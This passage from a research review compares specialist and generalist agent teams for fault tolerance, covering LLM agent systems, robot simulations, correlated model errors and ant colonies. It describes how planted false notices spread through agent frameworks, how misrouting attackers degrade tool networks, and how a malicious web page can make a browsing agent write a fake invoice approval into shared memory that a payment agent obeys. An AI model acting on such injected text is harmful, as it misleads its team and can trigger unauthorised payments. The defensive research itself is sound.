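While few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how connected the team is. If every agent reads messages from five others, ρ is 5 and βρ is 1.85. δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no rate of recovery could stop the initial spread. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever gave up the claim.

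The condition is less useful for a one-way chain. There ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no sustained growth, but the first agent's error can still reach the last.

To test how far errors spread, the researchers gave the first agent in each of six popular systems an outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even though some of those systems included reviewing agents. The researchers had placed the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which gave the notice unusual authority. Agents could also adopt the notice without failing the task.

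In the two systems with a central agent, the starting point made a large difference:

| System | Agents that adopted an error from the central agent | Agents that adopted an error from an ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

An ordinary member's error can reach the others only through the central agent, which can therefore stop it from spreading, but no other agent blocks the central agent's own errors. This fits the good results that Huang and colleagues report for hierarchical systems, since they made a debater or solver fail and left the higher agent intact.

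Errors also become harder to correct over time, because agents build new work on them. In one workflow, the team had produced the equivalent of one round of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at the second step, and 3.9 rounds by the sixth step.

As a defence, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and blocks contradictions. Depending on its settings, it checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or marks them as unverified. The filter kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

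### When nobody else has the tool

Specialists may also depend on one another to pass on requests. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) tests this in networks where each tool belongs to exactly one agent. A task requires up to five tools in a given order, and each tool turns text into a code that no agent can guess without the tool. Agents know only their own tools and their immediate neighbours, so requests often have to pass through several agents to reach the one with the right tool.

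Even without attackers, a simple agent based on Qwen3.8 27B completed only 5.2 per cent of tasks. The completion rate rose to 53.7 per cent when agents exchanged information with their neighbours in advance and learned from earlier requests.

The researchers then made some agents send requests to the least promising neighbour. Success fell to 22.5 per cent with one such attacker, 13.5 per cent with two and 3.2 per cent with three. The tasks failed because requests did not reach the agents that owned the required tools. Those agents could still do their jobs, and the attackers did not break any tools or falsify any results.

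A corrupted specialist that also passes on requests can harm tasks outside its speciality. Cheng and colleagues found that attackers did the most damage in well-connected positions and at points that linked different subject areas. In one of their networks of 1,000 agents, a typical agent had 4 neighbours and the best-connected one had 95. Well-connected agents in that kind of network also tended to have more tools, so losing such an agent could remove both a route and a specialist.

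Copies of the tools would provide spare specialists, but requests would still need to reach them. Sending every request to all neighbours can bypass a bad route. This method completed 40.6 per cent of tasks when there were no attackers, but it required many messages.

### Shared memory and access

Messages can spread instructions as well as false claims. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attacks that start with one agent and pass through others. A corrupted agent can use permissions it does not have if another agent that has them treats its messages as orders.

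For example, one agent might read websites while another makes payments. The first has no access to the bank account, as the principle of least privilege requires. Text on a malicious website could still cause it to write "the manager has approved this invoice" in a shared notebook. If the payment agent trusts the notebook, the attacker succeeds without breaking into the account. Limiting each agent's access therefore works only if agents with more access check what they receive.

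Shared memory also lets a fault last beyond one conversation, because a false note can mislead every agent that reads it later, even after the system has replaced the agent that wrote it. Jing and colleagues point out that undoing the damage is much harder than in a system with one agent, because operators have to work out which agent and which message caused it.

Some researchers suggest dividing memory into separate parts, giving agents different privileges and monitoring how information moves through the team. They expect these measures to stay effective longer than filters that only look for suspicious text, though they base this on many separate studies rather than a direct comparison. Dividing memory can also limit what agents know about the rest of the team. In *DecArena*, agents that knew little about the rest of the network could rarely find the tools they needed.

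### Separating specialisation from other differences

Few studies vary agents' specialisation while keeping the model, connections and budget fixed. Huang and colleagues compared systems that differed in structure, number of agents and number of answers to each sub-task. Kim and colleagues controlled the model and budget but varied the connections, and treated specialisation as a separate question. In *ResMAS*, every agent answers the same question, while in *DecArena* each tool has a single owner. The performance drops in these two studies are not comparable because the tasks and faults also differ.

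A more direct test could compare two teams of nine agents, with the same model, links and total number of model calls. In the specialised team, each agent would have one of three roles, with three agents per role. In the general team, every agent would do all three roles and spend a third of its calls on each. Two corrupted agents with the same role would win the vote on that role by two to one in the specialised team. In the general team, two corrupted agents would lose every vote by seven to two, provided that the honest agents could still find the right answer with a third of their calls.

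## Simulations of specialist and generalist agents and robots

Simulations make controlled comparisons easier because researchers can train agents from scratch and change one feature of a team at a time. Many simulations measure only how well a team performs when nothing fails. Their results still matter for fault tolerance because they indicate how much performance a designer gives up by choosing generalists to provide redundancy or specialists to confine faults.

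### When two cooks can work in parallel

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) proposes that specialists do better where generalists would have to wait for each other. The researchers trained pairs of agents to play Overcooked, a game in which cooks make and serve soup in a small kitchen. Two generalists can work side by side, each making whole soups. Two specialists divide the steps, so that one might fill the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves.

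Their rule adapts Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from running a job on several processors. If a fraction f of the job can run s times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For two cooks, the corresponding formula is

S = 1 / Σᵢ(fᵢ/sᵢ),

where fᵢ is the share of the time that step i takes. The number sᵢ is 2 if both cooks can do the step at once and 1 if they cannot.

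Suppose cooking takes half the time and carrying takes the other half. With one pot, two cooks can carry in parallel but not cook in parallel, so S = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. With two pots, S is 2. With one pot and a passage that fits only one cook at a time, S is 1 and a second generalist adds nothing. The lower S is, the more the rule favours specialists. The rule does not calculate how fast specialists would be, so it cannot give the exact point at which they become better.

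To measure specialisation, the researchers compared how often each agent performed actions such as picking up onions or serving soup. The score is 0 if both agents performed the same actions in the same proportions, and 1 if they had no actions in common.

The first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens. Pairs specialised less where S was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. The average score was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. Agents also specialised more in larger kitchens, which the rule does not explain.

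In the second experiment, every kitchen was the same size. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and S alone correctly predicted whether a pair would score above or below 0.5 in 91 per cent of test cases, compared with 74 per cent in the first experiment. The average score was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

The third experiment enlarged the kitchens without changing the best strategy for a three-onion soup, which was for both agents to make whole soups. From the smallest kitchen to the largest, the average specialisation score rose from 0.31 to 0.75 and the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents specialised because the general strategy was harder to learn when they had more floor to explore, and they performed worse as a result. Spontaneous specialisation in a team is therefore weak evidence that specialisation suits the task.

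None of these experiments removed an agent, but the rule implies that where S is close to 2, a designer can use two generalists that can replace each other and lose little speed. Where S is close to 1, the designer may have to choose between a faster pair of specialists and a slower pair of generalists that can keep working after losing one agent.

### What specialists cost to train

If designers choose the roles themselves, they have to train a separate controller for each role. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is worthwhile for simulated robots that gather objects as leafcutter ants gather leaves. The objects start at the top of a slope, and the nest is beyond the bottom. A generalist carries each object all the way to the nest. In a specialist pair, a dropper lets objects slide down the slope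 into a storage area, and a collector takes them from there to the nest.

An evolutionary algorithm trained a small neural network for each behaviour by repeatedly testing 100 networks and making slightly altered copies of the better ones. Each robot trained alone. With seven objects available, the best generalists delivered five on average, the best droppers four and the best collectors 4.7. In tests of pairs, two generalists outperformed a dropper and a collector.

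A specialist pair can deliver only as much as its weaker member can handle, and its robots have to find and pick up every object twice. A specialist that left its area also received sensor readings it had never encountered in training.

Two collectors with equal training scores performed very differently when paired with the same dropper. One searched the whole storage area, while the other circled on one side of it and missed objects elsewhere. This weakens the engineering argument for modules, because testing the collectors separately did not show which would work well in a team.

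The result depends partly on whether one counts the training budget in trials or in simulated time. The dropper and collector together had twice as many trials as the generalist but only half as much simulated time, because their trials lasted one minute instead of four. Leopardi and colleagues also trained each behaviour only three times and tested only two robots together. More training might reverse the result.

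### Different tasks favour different teams

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 2 to 16 agents on 30 mathematical tasks. Each group had to find the values of 32 variables that gave the highest score. Each agent controlled its own share of the variables and could also take into account those of the agents it was linked to.

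The researchers define specialists as agents with few links and generalists as agents with many. The generalists understand more of the group's work but cannot do one another's jobs, so they do not provide redundancy as spare workers.

Groups with many links between agents did better when the difficulty was finding new solutions, choosing between options or coordinating actions, but groups with few links and a few well-connected mediators did better when the difficulty was balancing conflicting goals. One possible reason is that closely linked agents settle on a compromise before finding a better one.

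The results also depended on how far an agent could change its variables in one step. The table gives average scores for groups of eight, where 1 is the best possible.

| Largest change per step, as a share of each variable's range | Score, no links | Score, all linked | Steps, no links | Steps, all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97 | 91 |

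Extra information helps an agent that takes tiny steps to judge which direction improves its result. When an agent takes larger steps, each link adds variables to the problem it has to search, so its limited number of attempts covers a smaller share of the possibilities. The agents were standard optimisation algorithms, and the pattern for large steps reversed when Meluso and colleagues used agents that tried values at random. The study therefore supports matching the team to the task, but its numbers do not apply directly to language models or robots.

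### Specialisation without a planner

The agents in Overcooked shared a reward, but competition can also make learners specialise. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), eight learners make forecasts from real data, such as weather, traffic and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions change from round to round, for example between clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather. Each learner picks one of five forecasting methods, and only the learner with the best result updates what it knows. This makes it better at choosing a method for those conditions, so it is more likely to win when they return.

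Li measures how narrow a learner has become with

specialisation index = 1 − H/log R,

where R is the number of possible conditions. H is the entropy of the learner's preferences, which is a measure of how evenly they are spread. The index is 0 for a learner with equal preferences and 1 for a learner that prefers only one condition. With four conditions, a learner with 70 per cent of its preference on one and 10 per cent on each of the others scores 0.32.

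Competition alone produced an average index of 0.33, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. Adding a bonus for learners in their favourite conditions raised the average to 0.75. Competition therefore caused some specialisation on its own, but the strongest specialisation needed the bonus.

With the bonus, the specialised populations forecast 26.5 per cent better on average than populations in which every learner used the single best method. But Li did not compare them with a generalist that switched methods as conditions changed, so the gain may come from using several methods rather than having several specialists.

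This kind of competition can also reduce redundancy. Since only the winner learns, the runner-up gets no useful practice and may be a poor substitute if the winner fails. Rewarding several learners in each round would train more substitutes, but Li expects it would weaken specialisation.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced direct competition with a market. All the agents run on the same language model but have different instructions and sometimes different tools. They work as follows:

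1. Each agent decides whether it can help with the current state of the task. Those that can help enter an auction with a fixed bid.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent's payment leaves the market.
3. An agent whose action earns a reward from the task keeps it.
4. Between tasks, every agent pays rent. The software removes bankrupt agents, and creates new ones by altering the instructions of rich agents or correcting those of failed ones.

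Suppose agent A bids 3 and prepares some data. Agent B then pays A its bid of 5, uses the data and earns a reward of 10. A makes a profit of 2 and B makes a profit of 5. A never receives the reward directly, but it profits because its work was useful to B. No central program has to work out how much each agent contributed.

On a test of financial research, a market of specialists with one of four tools each averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a single agent with all four. The evidence from mathematics is weaker. Agents limited to short answers reached 57.0 per cent in their best run, compared with 51.9 per cent for an unrestricted single agent, but they averaged 43.9 per cent over several runs.

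Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to the financial market. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and in web search grew to five to eight agents each. The specialists' instructions had come to include precise rules for avoiding mistakes with their own tools, whereas the generalist's had become a long list of general precautions. In this one test, access to all four tools was not enough to win auctions.

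The market also created several agents for the same job, which gives it some redundancy against crashes, but not against flaws in the model they share. The auction offers little protection against a corrupted agent, because a high bid is enough to win control. During training, such an agent would lose money and go bankrupt. After training, the software runs the auctions without payments, so nothing would remove an agent corrupted later. This follows from the published design, but the team did not test it.

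### Learning to cope with a narrower gap

Some simulations change the environment during training to test whether a team can adapt. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) simulated two robots of different sizes joined by a rigid link. The robots must pass through two gaps in a wall to reach their goal. At first either robot fits through either gap, but later one gap becomes too narrow for the larger robot.

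The researchers compared training two robots with separate policies and training them with one shared policy. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into an action.

| Training rounds | Gaps | Separate policies | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Learn the task | Learns the task |
| 100–700 | One narrow | Success falls to about half, then recovers | Success falls to about half and stays there |
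| 700–900 | Both wide | Succeed | Succeeds |
| After 900 | One narrow again | Keep succeeding | Success falls again |

The robots with separate policies learned to send the larger one to the wider gap. They kept this skill through 200 rounds in which they did not need it.

Separate policies may have an advantage partly because the robots lack information. In an earlier passage task, described in *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023), the robots could not observe their own sizes. Robots with a shared policy could not tell which of them should take the smaller gap, and they never got through.

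In another task, two identical robots carried a load that was closer to one of them. With a shared policy, each robot could infer its position from its observations, and the pair performed as well as with separate policies. But adding noise to the observations after training reduced performance more with the shared policy than with separate ones. One policy can therefore contain several roles, but each robot has to recognise its role from information that may be unreliable.

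These tests disturbed the robots' surroundings or sensors but did not disable either robot. Separate policies would not have helped if one robot had broken down, because there was no third robot to replace it.

### Measuring how differently agents behave

During rounds 700 to 900, both pairs succeeded equally often, so their success rates did not reveal that only one pair could cope with a narrow gap. A measure of behavioural diversity did. For each pair of agents, i and j, Bettini and colleagues calculate d(i, j), the average difference between the actions that their policies would choose from the same observations. The diversity of a team of n agents is the average over all pairs:

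diversity = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), with each pair counted once.

It is 0 if all the agents would behave identically, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose a team has one attacker and one defender, and the distance between their policies is 1, so the team's diversity is 1. If each player gets an identical spare, the team has six pairs. Four contain an attacker and a defender, and two contain identical players, so the diversity falls to 4/6, or 0.67. With four attackers and four defenders, it is 0.57. Every player is as specialised as before, but the team has more redundancy.

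A low value can therefore mean that all the agents are generalists, or that a team of specialists has many spares. The measure is useful for following one team through training, but it cannot replace separate measurements of specialisation and redundancy.

More diversity can make a team perform worse. In simulated football, Bettini and colleagues set a team's diversity by adding an adjustable individual part to a policy that all the players shared. In one two-a-side game, a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. Players with identical policies all chased the ball. In one five-a-side game, players with no limit on their diversity failed to learn the task because they could not share common skills.

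Some five-a-side teams with a controlled amount of diversity developed a goalkeeper, although nobody had assigned that role. A diverse team won 50.6 per cent of 10,000 matches against a team with identical policies. The researchers did not remove the goalkeeper, so the matches do not show how much worse such a team would play without its only specialist in defending the goal.

### Learning other positions by rotation

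A fixed role can stop agents from learning to help one another. In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) simulated a supply chain with four stations, each run by one agent. An agent earns a reward for every item it processes, but each item has a 25 per cent chance of breaking the station. Repairing it takes two agents, so another agent has to leave its own station to help.

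The agents learned to repair one another's stations when the researchers assigned them random positions at the start of each episode, but not when each agent always had the same position. An agent with a fixed position could earn some reward by staying at its station and would lose items by leaving, so it had little reason to help unless the others already helped in return. Rotation gave the agents experience of several positions, but they took longer to learn.

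The agents' help depended on their partners, so one unhelpful agent could change how a working neighbour behaved. In one test, the researchers replaced the third agent with one that had never learned to repair other stations. The fourth agent then stopped repairing the third agent's station, although it had learned to do so with other partners.

Unexpectedly, the agents helped one another less when stations could repair themselves, and the group's total reward did not improve significantly. These effects depend on each agent having its own reward. Agents rewarded for the whole group's output would have a more direct reason to help.

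### Deciding which spare to use

Spares create a different problem, because the agents have to agree on who does what. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with four components that gradually wear out. Each component has an agent that decides when to inspect or repair it. The paper compares the agents' costs with those of a nearly perfect central planner.

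If the system needed all four components, the agents' results were on average 0.3 per cent worse than the planner's. If it needed only one, leaving three spares, the average gap was 10.3 per cent. The best method reduced this to 6.3 per cent. The agents still did better than conventional maintenance rules that the researchers had tuned for each system.

A smaller example shows why spares make coordination harder. Suppose two components are broken, each repair costs 1, and a system failure costs 10. If the system needs both components, each agent should always repair its own. The total cost is 2, and the agents do not need to coordinate.

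If the system needs only one component, the best plan is for exactly one agent to make a repair, at a cost of 1. If the agents cannot communicate and follow the same policy, the best they can do is for each to make the repair with a probability of 90 per cent, which gives an average cost of 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1², or 1.9. This is 90 per cent above the best possible cost but still slightly below the cost of the system without a spare, so a larger gap from the optimum does not mean that redundancy has made the system worse.

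The agents in this example could also reach the lowest cost if one always made the repair and the other never did. Different roles can thus reduce the cost of using redundancy.

The results of these simulations are compatible, because how much agents differ, whether their roles are fixed and how many spares there are can vary separately. In the passage task, the robots had to behave differently from one another, and there were no spares. In the supply chain, every agent had its own neural network whether or not it rotated between roles, so rotation did not require identical policies. The maintenance study changed how many components the system could lose. A designer could combine these features, for example by training six robots with separate policies, rotating them through three roles and assigning two robots to each role.

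### From toy worlds to real systems

The mechanisms in these simulations are more likely to apply to real robots than the numbers are. Two real robots, like two simulated cooks, cannot use a narrow passage at once, but the 10.3 per cent gap depends on a particular set of components and costs. Bakker and colleagues say they do not expect their conclusions to apply generally.

Results about how much training agents need may transfer least well to teams of language-model agents. The simulated robots had to learn every skill from scratch, so a broader role meant more to learn, whereas a language-model agent may need only new instructions. The robot results are more relevant where agents still have to learn physical skills or gain experience that instructions cannot replace.

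The simulations also leave out most kinds of corruption. The unhelpful agent in the supply chain withheld its work but did not send false information. Experiments with faulty language-model agents give better evidence of how a corrupted member can mislead the others.

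## Measurements of how often different models make the same errors

A spare learner helps only if it is right when the others are wrong. Failures in the ring of twelve learners were mostly assumed to be independent, and the experiments on agent teams used faults planted in chosen agents, so neither shows how often real models fail together. Researchers can measure this by giving several models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

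### The effective number of learners

The usual measure is ρ, the average correlation between two learners' errors. It is 0 if one learner's mistakes are no help in predicting another's, and 1 if the two always go wrong together. When N learners are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, averaging their answers reduces error as much as averaging the answers of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

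independent learners. For ten learners, this effective number is 10 if ρ is 0, 10/3.7 or 2.7 if ρ is 0.3, and 10/7.12 or 1.4 if ρ is 0.68.

| Learners | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Extra learners soon stop helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula is only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose each learner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that all the learners give the same answer on a share ρ of the questions and err independently on the rest. A vote among three learners is then wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if ρ is 0, 5.0 per cent if it is 0.3 and 7.7 per cent if it is 0.68. With ρ at 0.68, a vote among even a thousand learners would be wrong at least 6.8 per cent of the time.

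None of this applies to hardware crashes, where identical copies on separate machines are enough.

### Copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. All ten ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and each could see the current market price before betting. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent agents. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did no better.

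The team then compared four model families. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Pairs of different models averaged 0.40. At that correlation, ten learners would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between copies to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kind of answer that people prefer. They compared models before and after this step:

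| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

They explain that preference training concentrates a model's answers on a single option, so copies that might have disagreed now give the same answer. The Princeton model's accuracy was close to chance before the training, which may explain its very low starting correlation. The larger Tulu model also became 10 points more accurate, so a team might still gain from preference training even though its members became more alike. The comparison is between copies of the same model, so it does not establish that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

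Choosing words more randomly also makes copies differ more. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9 per cent.

### Models from different developers

The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

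When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on HELM, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Shared errors matter for voting because learners that make different mistakes split their votes. If three of five learners are wrong but choose three different answers, the two that are right still win.

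Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had none of these things in common. On HELM, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide less variety than a buyer would expect. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

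Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's answers. A model tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Panels of models that grade text have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* points out that such a failure looks like successful confirmation to an operator. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how prediction markets had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and combining the models raised accuracy by 1 point, compared with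 about 9 expected from independent errors.

The highest error correlations between models from different companies come from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

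Some of the outcomes had probably leaked into the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Excluding these questions raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. However, this filter would miss outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

For comparison, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the events produce part of the correlation. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone would determine how wrong each was.

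### Hard questions or shared flaws

Differences in question difficulty can make two models' errors correlate even when neither model influences the other and they share no special flaw. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model is wrong on 5 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones, with the two models erring independently on any given question. Each model is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall, so a baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 9 per cent of questions. In fact both are wrong on about 15 per cent, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.3.

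Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to earlier studies, including the survey of multiple-choice questions, which Garg also worked on. They reanalysed the survey's two leaderboards using a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty removed much of the unexpected agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

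However, the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the unexpected agreement almost vanished, and returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the question. The Hugging Face data do show some real similarity, because the models cluster more by developer than by skill. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to justify the baseline on other grounds.

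If every learner gets a question wrong, their vote will be wrong too, whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model may lack a flaw that the learners share but will not make a hard question easier.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated two kinds of dependence between errors using 2.5 million answers to estimation problems, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. For a given question, the errors of two copies of a model were almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across all questions, the correlation was 0.91. If the true answer is a million and a model's guesses scatter independently around ten thousand, averaging them only gives a more precise estimate of ten thousand.

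Teams of thirty copies reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the median case. If the guesses had scattered around the right answer, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent. Three rounds of discussion removed 93 per cent of the disagreement within teams but did not change the shared error.

Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. All 15 models in the study were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so stronger models may have smaller shared errors on the kind of problems tested.

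### What voting still gains

Learners that make correlated errors can still be worth combining, but even separately written programs can share many errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, testing 48 programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

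Voting among three programs nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program, which had an unusual fault and failed 10,469 times. The other 47 failed 173 times on average, so the benefit for a typical program was smaller, and voting was much less effective against the common fault.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain.

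### Limits set by shared data

Some shared errors are unavoidable if the learners train on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied the probability that all learners in a group get the same input wrong. If each learner is wrong about an input with probability 0.2 and trains on an independent dataset, three learners all fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they share a single dataset, they may do no better than one learner.

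Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that the learners need to recognise, and the dataset describes 1,000 people. There is a 37 per cent chance that the dataset contains nobody from the group, in which case every learner may fail on the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes a dataset of about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.01 per cent takes about 9,200, however many learners there are. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

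Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce a learner that avoids these errors. For methods whose results depend little on which sample they receive, the probability that every run fails falls exponentially with the number of runs. A designer can also split the data between two learners, which makes their errors more independent but gives each learner less data.

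### Different roles on one model

Several studies directly test whether different prompts or roles make copies of one model fail at different times. The effect ranges from negligible to moderate.

Nogueira and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Five programs written with the same kind of prompt achieved 42 per cent of the possible gain from voting, and programs written with a mixture of prompts achieved 44 per cent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 judges, which were about as useful as 2.6 independent ones. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new model family.

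In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), one model plays five medical specialists who discuss a case and vote on a list of possible diagnoses. Giving the agents different roles made their errors only slightly less correlated. With Qwen, the correlation was 0.69 between agents in the same role and 0.65 between agents in different roles. For a group of five, that raises the effective number of independent agents from 1.3 to 1.4. With Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

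The panel still found 61 per cent of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53 per cent for a single answer and 54 per cent for a vote among 35 repeated answers. A likely reason is that the other specialists can adopt one specialist's unusual suggestion during the discussion, whereas a simple vote would discard it. Assigning roles can therefore widen the search for answers without making errors much more independent.

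Begin and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave ten agents roles such as sceptic and domain expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 between different models, with no loss of accuracy. The result may depend heavily on the task. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the correlation between a sceptic and an advocate running on the same model ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another.

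*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses a simple model to show that errors shared by agents in different roles limit the benefit of adding more agents. Suppose each agent's error has a variance of 2, half from misleading evidence that every agent sees and half from misreading that evidence. If half of the misreading variance comes from the shared base model, adding agents cannot reduce the variance of the group's error below 1.5.

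In all these tests, agents with different roles worked on the same problem. None of the studies measures whether specialists with separate tasks, such as a planner and a programmer, fail at the same time because they run on the same model. To find out, researchers could give the whole team the same misleading document or unusual request and count how many of its tasks go wrong. Until then, designers should not assume that separate roles on one base model will fail independently.

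## Studies of specialised workers in insect colonies

Engineers who design robot swarms and computer networks often use insect colonies as models. Colonies divide their work without a central controller, and their workers range from strict specialists to generalists. Computer scientists, engineers and a biologist together wrote *Costs of task allocation with local feedback* (Radeva, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2017), a study of extra workers in colonies and other multi-agent systems. Biologists can also cause a crash fault in a colony by removing every specialist in one task, then see whether other workers replace them. Researchers have rarely done this with teams of trained agents.

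### Removing the specialists

McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, studied ants that carry the colony's larvae and pupae, known as brood, to warm parts of the nest. They formed two groups of 200 workers from each of six Florida carpenter ant colonies. One end of the nest floor was at 27°C, the temperature these ants choose for their brood, and the rest was at 23°C. Twice a day the researchers moved the warm strip to the opposite end, and workers carried the brood there.

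At the end of each day for ten days, the researchers removed workers from two groups. One group lost every worker that had carried brood, and the other lost the same number of workers that had not. The researchers then returned all the ants.

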